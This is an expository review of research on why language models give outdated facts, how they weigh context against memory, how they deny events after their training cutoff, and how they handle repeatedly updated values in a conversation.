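In their abstract, Hossain and colleagues say that their findings indicate "a representational preference rather than a knowledge gap". This describes the conflict cases, which they selected because the model could be made to give the newer name, so it would be a mistake to apply it to outdated answers in general.

The numbers for Llama 3.1 8B show why. The model preferred the older name in 54.0% of 8,746 cases, or about 4,723. About 5,781 cases passed the filter, and 596 of these were conflicts. So only

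596 / 4,723 ≈ 12.6%

of the outdated preferences come with evidence that the model can recover the newer name.

This count may include cases in which the model didn't know the newer name at all. If the model preferred the old name in all 2,965 cases that failed the filter, 1,758 outdated preferences remain among the cases that passed, and the 596 conflicts are 34% of those. If it preferred the old name in fewer of the failed cases, the share is lower. So for at least two thirds of the outdated preferences that passed the filter, the date didn't make the newer name the model's top choice.

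The 54% figure is hard to interpret. A model that knew neither name would prefer the older one about half the time, and the dataset includes many obscure offices, such as those in two different places called Fântânele. Some of the handovers also happened in 2024, after Llama's cutoff of December 2023.

The dataset has a more serious problem. Each pair of consecutive officeholders forms a case, so the "newer" name isn't necessarily the current one. One case is the 2012 handover from Nicolas Sarkozy to François Hollande as president of France. Llama's training data runs to 2023, so the model should answer the undated question with Emmanuel Macron. If it rates Sarkozy above Hollande, the test counts this as an outdated preference, even if the model would correctly answer Macron.

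In evolveQA, models picked the right option after 32% to 45% of their outdated answers, whereas adding a date here led Llama to the right answer in 12.6% of cases. Much of the gap probably comes from the tests, since evolveQA's options include the correct answer and a date only hints at it. The rough correction for guessing lowers evolveQA's range to between 10% and 27%, which is not far from Llama's figure. The two studies also used different facts, and evolveQA tested models trained as assistants. Together, they suggest that models could give a newer fact for a minority of their outdated answers, though probably not a negligible one. The rest may not all reflect ignorance, since a better hint might recover more of the newer facts.

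### Looking for the preference inside the model

Hossain and colleagues also tried to find where in the network the conflict cases are decided. A language model processes text through a stack of layers (28 or 32 in these models). For each token, it keeps a long list of numbers, called an activation, which every layer updates.

*Activation patching* tests whether an activation at a given layer affects the answer. Researchers run the dated question through the model and save the last token's activation at, say, layer 20. They then run the undated question, replace its activation at the same point with the saved one, and let the remaining layers run. If the model now assigns the newer name a higher probability than the older one, the saved activation carried enough information to change the answer. Repeating this at every layer shows where such information appears.

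Patching had almost no effect in roughly the first 60% of the layers. After that its effect rose sharply, and at the best layer it reversed the answer in 72% to 85% of the conflict cases. The best layer was number 23 of 28 in both Qwen models, but the last one in Llama. Replacing the activation at the last layer comes close to copying over the dated question's answer, so a high rate there is unsurprising and doesn't show where the model stores the two facts or how it chooses between them.

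In a second experiment, the researchers averaged the difference between the dated and undated activations over many conflicts. This gives a direction, which they could add to the activation of an undated question in order to steer the model towards the newer name. As a control, they added a random direction of the same size. The effects in the conflict cases, next to those of patching and of simply putting a date before the question, were:

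| Model | Date before the question | Patching at the best layer | Steering | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 61% | 72% | 52% | 26% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 78% | 85% | 62% | 18% |
| Mistral 7B | 79% | 82% | 29% | 24% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81% | 82% | 38% | 31% |

Steering clearly did more than random interference in the Qwen models, but its advantage was only 5 points in Mistral and 7 in Llama. Random interference reversed between a sixth and a third of the conflicts, which suggests that the models' preference for the old name was often slight. Steering worked about as well or better when the researchers added the direction at an early layer, where patching had done almost nothing. An intervention can therefore succeed at a layer that normally plays no visible part in the decision.

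The date prefix succeeded in 61% to 81% of cases, partly because a dated question had already reversed the model's preference in every one of them. The selection used "As of 2021, who was ...?" and the later test used "In 2021: Who is ...?", so the result mostly measures whether the second wording agrees with the first. Whether such prefixes are a useful remedy depends on how they affect all the other answers.

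All these experiments compare the probabilities of two given names. When Hossain and colleagues let the models write freely, the output often contained no name, and no method reliably produced the newer one. Base models are poor at answering questions, so they may still have the knowledge. But "recovering" a fact in this study never meant getting a model to state it reliably.

A system that could detect which questions involved a conflict could add a date or steer the model only where that would help. Hossain and colleagues trained a simple classifier to detect conflicts from the model's activations, but it failed. It ranked a random conflict above a random non-conflict 47% to 66% of the time, where chance is 50%. At the main threshold, it caught only 3% to 23% of the conflicts.

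An earlier version of the classifier had looked better because questions about the same company or country appeared in both its training and test data. When the researchers removed this overlap, the scores fell for every model. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) labels outdated recall separately from invented answers. Detection requires this distinction because a low-confidence answer can be either.

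### Why the older fact may win

The usual explanation is frequency: the model has seen A's name more often. This follows from how training works. Suppose that the phrase "the head of the company is" occurs 1,000 times in the training text, followed by A 900 times and by B 100 times, with nothing else to distinguish the two groups. Training adjusts the weights to minimise the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the name that actually followed. For this phrase the average is

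−0.9 log P(A) − 0.1 log P(B),

which is lowest at P(A) = 0.9 and P(B) = 0.1. The model then answers A, even if all 100 mentions of B are more recent. B becomes the default only when its mentions outnumber A's.

Adding a date to the question changes the best prediction. If text that mentions 2024 names B in 80 of 100 cases, a model should give B a probability of 0.8 after "in 2024". It can do this only if it connected names with dates during training. Even a model that has learned both facts correctly can give the outdated one when the question doesn't indicate a period.

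*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) followed the open model OLMo through its training and found that the more often a fact appeared in the text, the more likely the model was to recall it. The relationship was roughly linear in the logarithm of the number of appearances. *LMEnt* (2025) also found better recall for frequent facts, but within one stretch of training its models forgot some facts that appeared more than a thousand times and learned some that appeared fewer than ten times.

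A contradiction alone doesn't seem to make a model favour either version of a fact. Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, fine-tuned (further trained) four small models on invented biographies that gave two conflicting values for the same fact. The models assigned almost equal probabilities to both values, between 0.34 and 0.43 each, compared with 0.60 to 0.66 for a fact without a conflict. If a model consistently recalls the old value, something else must be causing it, most likely that the old value is mentioned more often in the training data.

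Models can give older answers far more often than current ones. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* included 18 questions about recurring events, such as which city last hosted the Summer Olympics. Base versions of the open model OLMo 2 gave the current answer 4% of the time and one that used to be correct 81% of the time. These results can't separate the effect of an answer's age from the effect of how often it appears in text, because people have had longer to write about earlier host cities.

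None of these studies counts how often a real fact's old and new values appear in a model's training text and then checks which one the model recalls. Wallat, Jatowt and Anand suggested that frequency might explain the decline after 2015 or 2017, and Hossain and colleagues tested this only indirectly, by comparing models. Researchers could do such a count for OLMo, whose training text is public. Until someone does, frequency is the most likely explanation, but the size of its effect on changing facts is unknown.

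### Whether models register what they learned last

A model could in principle overcome the effect of frequency if it stored information about which of two facts it learned more recently, and there is some evidence that models do. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned the small model Llama 3.2 1B in six stages, each with questions and answers about a different group of historical figures. They replaced the 16,000 names with random strings or invented phrases such as "prickly cyan mouse", so that the model's earlier training could not reveal the order of the stages.

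Afterwards they asked the model about these aliases and recorded its activations. When they averaged the activations for each stage and projected the averages onto a suitable plane, the six points lay close to a straight line, in the order of training. A simple linear classifier could tell first-stage aliases from last-stage ones with about 90% accuracy, including aliases it hadn't been trained on. In a version with two stages, the researchers also trained the model to report when it had learned about an alias, and it answered correctly about 80% of the time.

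The signal seems to reflect the latest exposure more than the first. When the researchers trained the model again on one of the earlier groups, that group moved to the "most recent" end of the line. But longer training on a group also pushed it towards that end, so recency isn't the only factor. And after 30 more passes through all six groups mixed together, the classifier still distinguished the first group from the last with about 63% accuracy, although the model had now seen both equally recently. Differences in the model's confidence or in the size of the activations didn't explain the effect.

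This doesn't yet help with the question of who runs the company. No alias had two conflicting answers, so the experiment can't show whether a model would prefer the one it learned later. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also found no evidence that models use the signal when they answer ordinary questions. Even if they did, the signal would reflect the order of training, not of events. Developers usually shuffle their training text, so an old profile of A may come long after an article about B's appointment.

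## Testing whether a model accepts new information against its memory

If a model's weights hold only A's name, it can get B's name only from the context, and it then has to choose between the two. In the basic test, researchers ask a question without any documents to find out what the model remembers, then ask it again with a short passage that gives a different answer. The second answer shows whether the model followed the passage or its memory.

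Early results conflicted. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021), Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues replaced names in passages with other names and found that models tended to repeat the name they had memorised. In *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022), Chen, Zhang and Choi found that passages could override memory even when the memory was more accurate. In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (2023), Xie, Zhang and colleagues found that models readily followed a contradicting passage if it was coherent. Coherence may explain part of the disagreement, since a passage with only the name changed still contains details about the original person. But the models also changed between 2021 and 2023, so it is hard to say how much of the disagreement coherence explains.

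Later work examined when a model follows the passage it is given and when it follows its memory. *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) reports that *ClashEval* (2024) linked a model's choice to how far the passage differed from the model's own answer and how confident the model had been in that answer. Neither factor shows whether the fact could have changed.

### Whether changing facts are easier to overwrite

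A model should accept new information about who heads a company more readily than about where that person was born. Two studies from 2024 built datasets to test this and reached opposite conclusions. *DYNAMICQA* (Marjanović, Yu and colleagues) found that changing facts were harder to overwrite than stable ones, while *MULAN* (Fierro, Garneau and colleagues) found that they were easier. *Temporal Conflicts in LLMs* (Dey, Ounis and colleagues, 2026) repeated both studies and then applied each study's method to the other's data.

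The two studies measured different things. DYNAMICQA's main measure, the Coherent Persuasion score, captures how much a passage shifts a model's output. The model answers the same question several times without the passage and several times with it. Software sorts each set of answers into groups with the same meaning and averages the token probabilities within each group. The score is then

CP = (1 / RU) Σᵣ Σᵤ KL(pᵣ, pᵤ),

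where R and U are the numbers of groups without and with the passage, and pᵣ and pᵤ are the groups' average probabilities. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero if they are identical. A high score means that the passage changed the output a lot, but not necessarily towards the answer in the passage. DYNAMICQA therefore also reports how often a model was persuaded, meaning that it switched to the passage's answer.

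MULAN measures an update success rate. It takes facts that a model states correctly and with high confidence, and replaces each answer with a random alternative of the same kind. Each prompt consists of "Imagine that", the altered fact and an unfinished sentence about it. An update succeeds if the model completes the sentence with exactly the substitute.

Dey and colleagues confirmed both original findings. Their results for one model, Llama 2 Chat, show where the disagreement comes from:

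| Data | Measure | Stable facts | Changing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DYNAMICQA | Persuaded by the passage | 72.5% | 57.7% |
| DYNAMICQA | Update success | 44.3% | 26.6% |
| MULAN | Persuaded by the passage | 70.4% | 79.5% |
| MULAN | Update success | 38.7% | 52.4% |

The direction of the difference between changing and stable facts depends on the data rather than on the measure. Other models mostly fit this pattern, although one of the four that Dey and colleagues tested for update success on the DYNAMICQA data showed almost no difference.

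The likely reason is that the datasets use different criteria for which facts change. MULAN classifies facts by kind, while DYNAMICQA uses the number of times people edited the fact on Wikipedia. In DYNAMICQA, 1,369 of the 2,495 changing facts have an edit count of two, compared with one for stable facts. An editor may only have corrected a mistake or substituted a synonym. Some of these "changing" facts concern who directed a film, which doesn't change. MULAN's result is therefore probably the better guide to facts like who runs a company.

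The finding doesn't hold for every model. Dey and colleagues also tested three sizes of Google's Gemma 3. In the middle one, with 4 billion parameters, updates succeeded for 47% of changing facts and 38% of stable ones. In the smallest and largest, the two rates were almost equal. Dey and colleagues leave open whether context reliably resolves conflicts with a model's memory.

A model can also go along with a text without believing it, and a prompt that begins with "Imagine that" openly asks it to do so. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) put false facts in a small model's instructions. The unmodified model almost always named the prompt as its source when it used those facts. A bigger limitation of DYNAMICQA and MULAN is that both replace correct answers with conflicting ones, so a model that always kept its remembered answer would look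 robust.

### WIKIRECENTCHANGES: true updates and false ones

Wallat and colleagues avoid this problem by using both true and false passages. They built a dataset, WIKIRECENTCHANGES, from a copy of Wikidata dated 3 December 2025. It has about 2,350 facts with a start date or other date in 2025, such as an athlete's new team or a new officeholder, and a similar number of stable facts, such as birthplaces. The models they tested all had cutoffs before 2025 except Phi-4-mini, whose cutoff is March 2025.

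For each fact, a language model (Qwen3 14B) invented a plausible wrong answer, for example another team in the same league. It then wrote two passages of a few sentences each, one supporting the right answer and one supporting the wrong one. The true passages paraphrase Wikipedia, and the false ones adopt the same encyclopedic tone. This gives four combinations, which Wallat and colleagues illustrate with the baseball player Juan Soto:

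| | True passage | False passage |
|---|---|---|
| Birthplace (stable) | Santo Domingo: the passage agrees with memory | Havana: the model should keep its answer |
| Team (changed) | New York Mets: the model should accept the change | Chicago White Sox: the model can't tell that this is false just because players change teams |

Two of the combinations can show whether a model takes account of mutability. A model that does should accept a passage that names the Mets and reject one that names Havana. A passage that names Santo Domingo agrees with the model's memory. One that names the White Sox conflicts with it, but mutability doesn't help the model decide whether to accept the passage, as with the false report that C runs the company.

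A rough measure of discernment is the share of true updates that a model accepts minus the share of false passages about stable facts that it accepts. A perfect model would score 100 points, while a model that always follows the passage or always ignores it would score 0. The table shows this difference for all eight models, first for all stable facts and then only for those that the model had answered correctly without a passage.

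| Model | True updates accepted | False passages on stable facts accepted | Difference | False passages accepted, known facts only | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 83.0% | 95.1% | −12.1 | 91.2% | −8.2 |
| Phi-4-mini | 68.0% | 76.4% | −8.4 | 64.3% | +3.7 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 78.5% | 91.3% | −12.8 | 84.7% | −6.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 83.2% | 94.0% | −10.8 | 91.2% | −8.0 |
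| Qwen3 8B | 80.5% | 87.2% | −6.7 | 77.6% | +2.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.5% | 58.6% | −7.1 | 38.2% | +13.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 77.9% | 81.2% | −3.3 | 68.0% | +9.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 63.7% | 57.8% | +5.9 | 43.0% | +20.7 |

Only GPT-OSS-120B accepted true updates more often than false claims about stable facts, when all the stable facts are counted. This is a poor result, especially since the prompt told the models to evaluate the passage critically and not to use it just because it was there.

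The negative numbers don't mean that models prefer falsehoods. Even when given a true passage about a stable fact, the models matched the expected answer in only 86% to 94% of cases. Questions about changed facts seem to be harder to score, since a question like "Which position is held by ...?" can have several acceptable answers. Comparing only the false passages about changed and stable facts avoids some of this problem. For GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3 8B, whether the fact could have changed made almost no difference in that comparison. GPT-OSS-120B accepted 60.6% of false passages about changed facts and 57.8% of those about stable ones, and Qwen3 8B accepted 86.2% and 87.2%.

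However, accepting a false passage is not always a mistake. Without a passage, the models correctly answered only between about a third and 57% of the stable questions. One false passage describes Bert Folkard, whom Wikidata lists as an Australian citizen, as a marine scientist from New Zealand. A model with no information about Folkard has no basis for rejecting that description.

The larger models were less likely to accept a false passage when they could answer correctly from memory. Even so, GPT-OSS-120B accepted 43.0% of false passages in such cases, though each was only a few invented sentences. It accepted 77.4% when it couldn't answer correctly from memory. For the DeepSeek model, the figures were 91.2% and 95.4%. Wallat and colleagues say that this ability had little to no effect on whether models accepted a passage, which is fair for the DeepSeek model but not for GPT-OSS-120B.

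Some of the stable facts can also change. More than a quarter concern a person's citizenship, political party or religion, all of which a living person can change. When Wallat and colleagues used Qwen3 14B to classify the questions in the stable set, it labeled 32% as having changeable answers. A model may be reasonable in accepting a passage about a new party membership even if it remembers the old one.

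In this test, models given a true passage about a changed fact rarely returned to the answer they had given without it. They did so in 5% to 19% of cases, and some of those answers were already correct. GPT-OSS-20B accepted only about half of the true updates, but at least three in ten of its answers didn't match the passage, its earlier answer or the invented alternative.

### What models do with the knowledge that a fact can change

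Six of the eight models write out their reasoning before they answer. Wallat and colleagues had Qwen3 14B search that reasoning for cases in which a model used a fact's mutability to decide whether to trust the passage. Qwen3 14B's judgments agreed with a person's on 94% of a sample of 50.

Such reasoning appeared in 3% to 36% of responses about changed facts, depending on the model, but in at most 1.3% of responses about stable ones. Models seem to consider change only when a fact can change. The low figure for stable facts is not a failure in itself, because a model that remembers Soto's birthplace could reject Havana without writing that birthplaces are fixed. The high rates at which models accepted false passages are better evidence of a problem.

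The researchers then gave the models more help. One prompt stated today's date and the model's cutoff. Another stated both and also asked the model to pay special attention to whether the answer would change over time. With the second prompt, GPT-OSS-120B mentioned mutability in about 60% of its responses on changed facts, up from 20%. The acceptance rates changed as follows:

| Model | True updates | False updates | False passages on stable facts |
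|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 68.0% → 72.9% | 75.2% → 80.9% | 76.4% → 81.4% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 78.5% → 78.5% | 86.1% → 83.5% | 91.3% → 90.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 83.2% → 79.5% | 88.9% → 83.4% | 94.0% → 91.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 80.5% → 87.1% | 86.2% → 92.7% | 87.2% → 86.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.5% → 71.6% | 44.7% → 68.9% | 58.6% → 62.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 63.7% → 74.5% | 60.6% → 74.1% | 57.8% → 57.5% |

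Wallat and colleagues conclude that the prompt didn't improve factual accuracy, and it didn't help models reject false claims about stable facts. But the last three models responded to it roughly as they should under the Bayesian standard. They became more likely to accept a reported change and barely more likely, if at all, to accept a new birthplace. For GPT-OSS-120B, the difference between the two diagnostic rates rose from 5.9 to 17.0 points. That model also accepted more false reports of change, which is hard to avoid if the passage is its only evidence. Stating the dates alone accounted for 6.9 points of the 10.8-point gain on true updates.

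Where the reasoning fails depends on the size of the model. Wallat and colleagues examined 1,000 responses per model from each diagnostic combination. They checked whether the model noticed that the passage contradicted its memory, recognised whether the fact could change, and used this to decide. For the false passages, they chose the responses so that the model knew the answer in exactly half the cases. Qwen3 8B noticed a conflict in only 17% of these responses. GPT-OSS-120B noticed one in 42%, close to the 50% that could be expected at most, and commented on whether the fact could change in 79%. But it used that observation to decide in only 3.5%, compared with 63% for changed facts.

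A smaller model may therefore miss the contradiction, while a larger one may detect it, write that birthplaces don't change, and still answer "Havana". The reasoning a model writes before answering doesn't reliably show how it reached the answer, so improving that reasoning may not be enough.

On changed facts, GPT-OSS-120B also mentioned that the fact could change in 36% of responses when the prompt dated the passage to 2023, 28% when it gave no date, and only 20% when it dated the passage to 2025. This is surprising because a passage from after the cutoff gives a model the best reason to suspect that a fact has changed. Perhaps an obviously newer passage needs no further justification. Wallat and colleagues don't report how the passage's date affected the answers, so it's unclear whether this explanation is right.

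### When the prompt says which source to trust

None of the eight models was a leading closed model. Lai and Huang tested several closed models, none of which is among the most capable now. Their questions are about events with specific dates, such as whom Joe Biden picked as health secretary in December 2020, so the answers don't change. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote a true passage, a false one and one that didn't contain the answer. About half the events happened before the models' cutoffs and half after.

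This allows a similar calculation. A model should accept a true passage about an event after its cutoff and resist a false one about an event it could have learned about in training. The "neutral" prompt in the table told models to use both sources and, if the two conflicted, to give the answer they believed correct. The "checking" prompt told them to assess whether the passage was reliable, then answer from it or decline.

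| Model | True passages, new events | False passages, old events | Difference, neutral prompt | Difference, checking prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 86.2% | 33.9% | +52.3 | −3.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 86.9% | 42.7% | +44.2 | +3.2 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 86.6% | 82.1% | +4.5 | −9.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 82.7% | 79.9% | +2.8 | −23.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 82.0% | 80.8% | +1.2 | −24.3 |

With the neutral prompt, o4-mini and GPT-5.1 did far better than any model that Wallat and colleagues tested. The data and prompts differ, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but the gap between models within this study is just as large. Knowledge alone can't explain that gap, because GPT-4.1-mini accepted more than twice as many false passages as o4-mini, although the two could answer similar shares of the older questions without a passage (60% and 62%).

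The checking prompt removed almost all of this advantage. It raised o4-mini's acceptance of false passages about older events from 34% to 87%, and the increase was larger on questions that the model could answer unaided. It also made models decline to answer when the passage was true. GPT-5.1's accuracy with true passages about older events fell from 92% to 63%, nearly always because it declined. Both failures could occur on the same question. When asked which caucus two members of Congress tried to form in 2021, o4-mini declined when the passage gave the correct name and repeated the wrong name when the passage was false.

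The harm seems to come from the instruction to answer from the passage, not from the checking. On 902 questions about recent events, telling models to prioritize the passage made them accept more falsehoods, and adding the check reduced the number in all five models tested. Models know little about such events, so the same explanation may not hold for older ones. Another prompt warned about misleading passages and told models to prioritize their own knowledge. It restored 82.5% to 98.9% of the correct answers lost under the checking prompt and hardly affected accuracy when the passage was true.

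For events after the cutoff, the models accepted between 72% and 94% of the false passages under the neutral prompt. GPT-5.1 accepted 92% of the false passages and gave the right answer for 87% of the true ones. It could not tell them apart because it had nothing in memory to compare them with. That is a reason to look for a second source, although sources that disagree with each other are a separate problem.

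### Denying events after the cutoff

A model can also reject correct information about the present even though its training data doesn't cover it. In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release and told it that the year was 2025. According to Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025), the model rejected this. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* adds that its training data ended in 2024, that it had no internet connection at first, and that it accused Karpathy of trickery. Once online, it accepted the date and apologised. Similarly, in April 2025, a user of Google's developer forum reported in *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* that this earlier model had described dates in 2025 as "far in the future" and blamed the computer's clock.

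These denials were mistakes even before Karpathy or anyone else offered evidence. Models stay in use long after their training text ends, so a model that can identify 2024 as the end of its data should estimate that the year is 2025 or later. A user's statement to that effect should therefore match the model's own estimate.

A model with access to search may still doubt that new information is real. A LessWrong post from February 2026, *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, gives several examples from Gemini 3 Pro's written reasoning. Asked who leads the US Department of War, the model found news from 2026 and described it as a sign of "alternate reality or satire", but still correctly answered Pete Hegseth. GPT-OSS-120B showed the opposite problem, since it could reason correctly about a stable fact and then give the wrong answer. In another case, Gemini took the current date in the prompt as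 further evidence that someone was testing it, so developers can't assume that the model will believe the date they give it. The post is one user's account of a few questions, and it says that Gemini nearly always reached a reasonable answer.

The best-documented case of AI models denying a news event followed the US capture of the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro on 3 January 2026. That morning, the magazine Wired asked four AI services why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured him. It used the free default versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and the search service Perplexity, according to Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen," and Perplexity also rejected the premise. Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* reports that Claude and Gemini did not make this mistake.

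Some doubt would have been justified, since such a raid is improbable and the question cited no source. A model could reasonably say that it had no record of the raid and that the claim was surprising. But the version of ChatGPT that Wired used had a cutoff of September 2024, so its weights gave it no basis for a definite statement about January 2026.

Wired called these answers expected behaviour for models with a knowledge cutoff. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism, disagreed. When the Tow Center asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model within two days, so the more probable cause is that ChatGPT searches inconsistently. More news coverage may also have helped. Perplexity gave Wired another explanation, saying that its system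 had flagged the question as "likely fraud". The Tow Center points out that such answers can convince well-informed users that someone has deceived them.

No one seems to have systematically counted how often models deny real events. The closest measurements are of how often they decline to answer. In tests by Pęzik and colleagues, models declined between 13% (Gemma 3 4B) and 99% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) of questions about events after their apparent cutoffs. Training as an assistant probably contributes to these refusals. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, versions of OLMo 2 with this training declined 54% of questions about recurring events. Declining is often better than answering "That didn't happen", because a model lacks information about events after its cutoff and has no basis for denying them.

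More recent models seldom get such facts wrong if they can search and the user asks directly. *BlindToChange* (Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi, 2026) tested eight models with web access, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, on people who had died or left office after the models' cutoffs. When asked whether a named person was still alive, the models were right at least 96.5% of the time in nearly all configurations at high reasoning effort. Flat denial therefore looks much less common in systems that search. It is unknown how often the newest models still flatly deny such facts without search.

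Models still often fail to check whether a fact has changed. Phukan and colleagues also made requests that depended on the same facts without mentioning them. For example, they asked for veteran British computer scientists who could write a new foreword to a book. Tony Hoare was an obvious choice until he died in March 2026. They kept such a request only if the model named the person every time it answered without search, so that leaving the person out when it could search was unlikely to be chance. When models had their own company's search tool, their accuracy on deaths was a median of 27.5 points lower on these requests than on the direct questions at high reasoning effort, and 40.5 points lower at low effort.

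Most of the errors about deaths occurred because the models never checked whether the person was alive, not because they couldn't find out. At high effort, Claude Opus 4.7 answered 23% of these requests without searching. In the matching test on people who had left office, the median drop was smaller, at 15 points for high effort and 18.7 for low. Phukan and colleagues suggest that models are more likely to check officeholders because these change routinely. If so, how changeable a fact is has some effect on whether models search for it, even though it had so little effect on how the models in WIKIRECENTCHANGES treated false passages about stable facts.

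## Testing whether a model uses the latest of several statements in a conversation

When a user names A on Monday and B on Thursday in the same conversation, a model only has to use the later statement, without searching or using knowledge from training. If it still answers A, it makes an old-value error, which means returning an earlier value of something the context has since updated. Some researchers call this stale binding.

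Most tests of this ability use invented lists. A prompt might contain a stream of pairs such as "visual art: Braque", "tools: plunger" and "visual art: Pollock", in which every category keeps getting new values. The model then has to give the last value listed for each category. The pairings are arbitrary, so what the model learned in training is of little use.

Psychologists have long used similar lists to study human memory. They call it *proactive interference* when earlier information makes later information harder to recall, and researchers measure it by asking for the current value. In *retroactive interference*, later information makes earlier information harder to recall, so researchers ask for the first value.

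Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, measured proactive interference by giving models between 3 and 400 successive values for each of 46 categories. Each doubling of the number of values lowered accuracy by roughly the same number of percentage points. Telling models to forget the earlier values barely helped, and their wrong answers then tended to be values listed just before that instruction. It worked better to insert a question about the values so far and a made-up reply, as if that task were finished, and then continue the list. With this insertion, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well on 150 values per category as it otherwise did on 30 to 45.

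### Whether the first or the latest value is easier to recall

In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, Chattaraj and Raj (2026) gave 39 models identical lists with several values per category and asked for either the first or the latest value in each category. With three values per category, average accuracy was about 94% on both questions. With 300, it was 25% for the first value and 3% for the latest.

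They also gave each model an overall score for each question, based on the area under its accuracy curve, with a maximum of about 188. Every model scored higher on first values than on latest ones, but the gap varied widely. OpenAI's o1 scored 186.4 on first values and 22.0 on latest ones, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored 178.4 and 170.3. A model would score 22.0 if it answered everything correctly with three values per category and nothing correctly with ten or more. Such a sudden drop may have a different cause from the gradual decline of other models.

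The results look like a strong preference for early information, but the two questions also differ in difficulty. The 46 first values appear to come together at the start of the list, so a model can find them all in one place. The latest values are scattered among older ones. In a random order, a reader working backwards would need to go through about

46 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/46) ≈ 203

pairs, on average, to find the latest value of every category. About three quarters of those pairs would be out of date. Chattaraj and Raj argue that using the same list for both questions rules out a difference in search difficulty, but it doesn't rule out this one. Wang and Sun found that the arrangement matters. When they listed all of one category's values before moving to the next, accuracy stayed nearly perfect up to some number of values that depended on the model, and then fell abruptly to almost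 zero.

Models may have some bias towards early text. *Lost in the Middle* (2025) reports that a network that processed lists strictly from left to right recalled their beginnings especially well. T5, which can read its input in both directions, showed no such advantage. Most current language models also process text from left to right, but the experiment tested recall of whole lists, not of updated values.

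The evidence on model size is also unclear. Wang and Sun found that larger models resisted proactive interference better, but in the later study by Chattaraj and Raj, size explained 49% of the variation between models in scores on first values and only 6% on latest values. Developers of closed models rarely publish their sizes, so Chattaraj and Raj relied on estimates. They listed GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano at the same 2.5 trillion parameters, although the three models scored 99, 109 and 21 on latest values. Estimates this rough could easily hide a real effect of size.

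When models failed to give the latest value, they gave an earlier value from the right category in 56% of cases, gave no value in 43%, and almost never invented one. More than 97% of the wrong answers to the two questions expressed no uncertainty, so a user would have had no warning that a value was out of date.

### Separating old values from length

A list with more old values is usually also longer, and models may simply do worse on longer texts. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, separated the two effects. They repeatedly assigned new values to one variable and added unrelated lines to bring each prompt to 20, 40 or 80 lines. The small open model Qwen2.5-7B gave these shares of correct answers:

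| Old values in the prompt | 20 lines | 40 lines | 80 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91% | 85% | 70% |
| 8 | 51% | 45% | 38% |

The model was nearly perfect at the same lengths when there were no old values, so length made the problem worse but didn't cause it. Counting the tests with four old values, 331 of the model's 333 wrong answers were old values of the right variable. Larger models handled more updates but made the same kind of mistake. GPT-4o returned an old value in 7 of 50 cases when there were 64 old values in 320 lines.

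The wrong answers usually came from late in the sequence. With four old values, Qwen returned the most recent of them in 81% of its old-value errors and the first in none. In Chattaraj and Raj's shortest lists, by contrast, the mistaken values came mostly from the beginning. The tests differ too much to say why the results differ. A model can still recall the first value well when asked for it, even if it returns a fairly recent old value when asked for the current one.

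Putting the correct information later can also help models. *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026) reports that models were generally better at following the more recent of two conflicting sources when it came later in the prompt. Whether models favour earlier or later information therefore depends on the question, the arrangement and the model.

The answer format can hide how often a model gives an old value, much as multiple choice hid outdated answers in evolveQA. On a separate set of changing preferences, Qwen2.5-7B was correct about 70% of the time in both free answers and multiple choice. However, old preferences made up 82% of its errors in free answers and only 29% in multiple choice. Accuracy alone would not show this difference.

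### Mentioning an old value again

People often mention an old preference after replacing it. To test how models handle this, Guo and colleagues wrote 1,200 conversations in which a user changes preferences about food, music or ways of learning. In half of them, the user later says they still think about an old choice when comparing options. Qwen2.5-7B gave the current preference in 12% of those conversations and an old one in 85%. In the other half, it gave the current preference 66% of the time.

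Much of this effect came from the wording. A user who is "still thinking about" vegan food may be returning to it, so some of the answers counted as errors were defensible. When the researchers changed the remark to say the choice was no longer current, Qwen's accuracy rose from 12% to 62.5%, about the same as when they replaced the remark with neutral text. GPT-4o's rose from 80% to 98.5%.

They then compared pairs of conversations that contained the same messages and differed only in the position of a clear statement that an old preference no longer applied. Qwen returned an old value 15% of the time when the statement came 20 to 32 messages before the question, and 37% of the time when it came 2 to 8 messages before. GPT-4o never returned an old value. In conversations with more varied wording, the effect on Qwen was smaller, and Llama 3.1 8B didn't show it. So a remark such as "A used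 to run the company" just before the question may be enough to make some small models answer "A".

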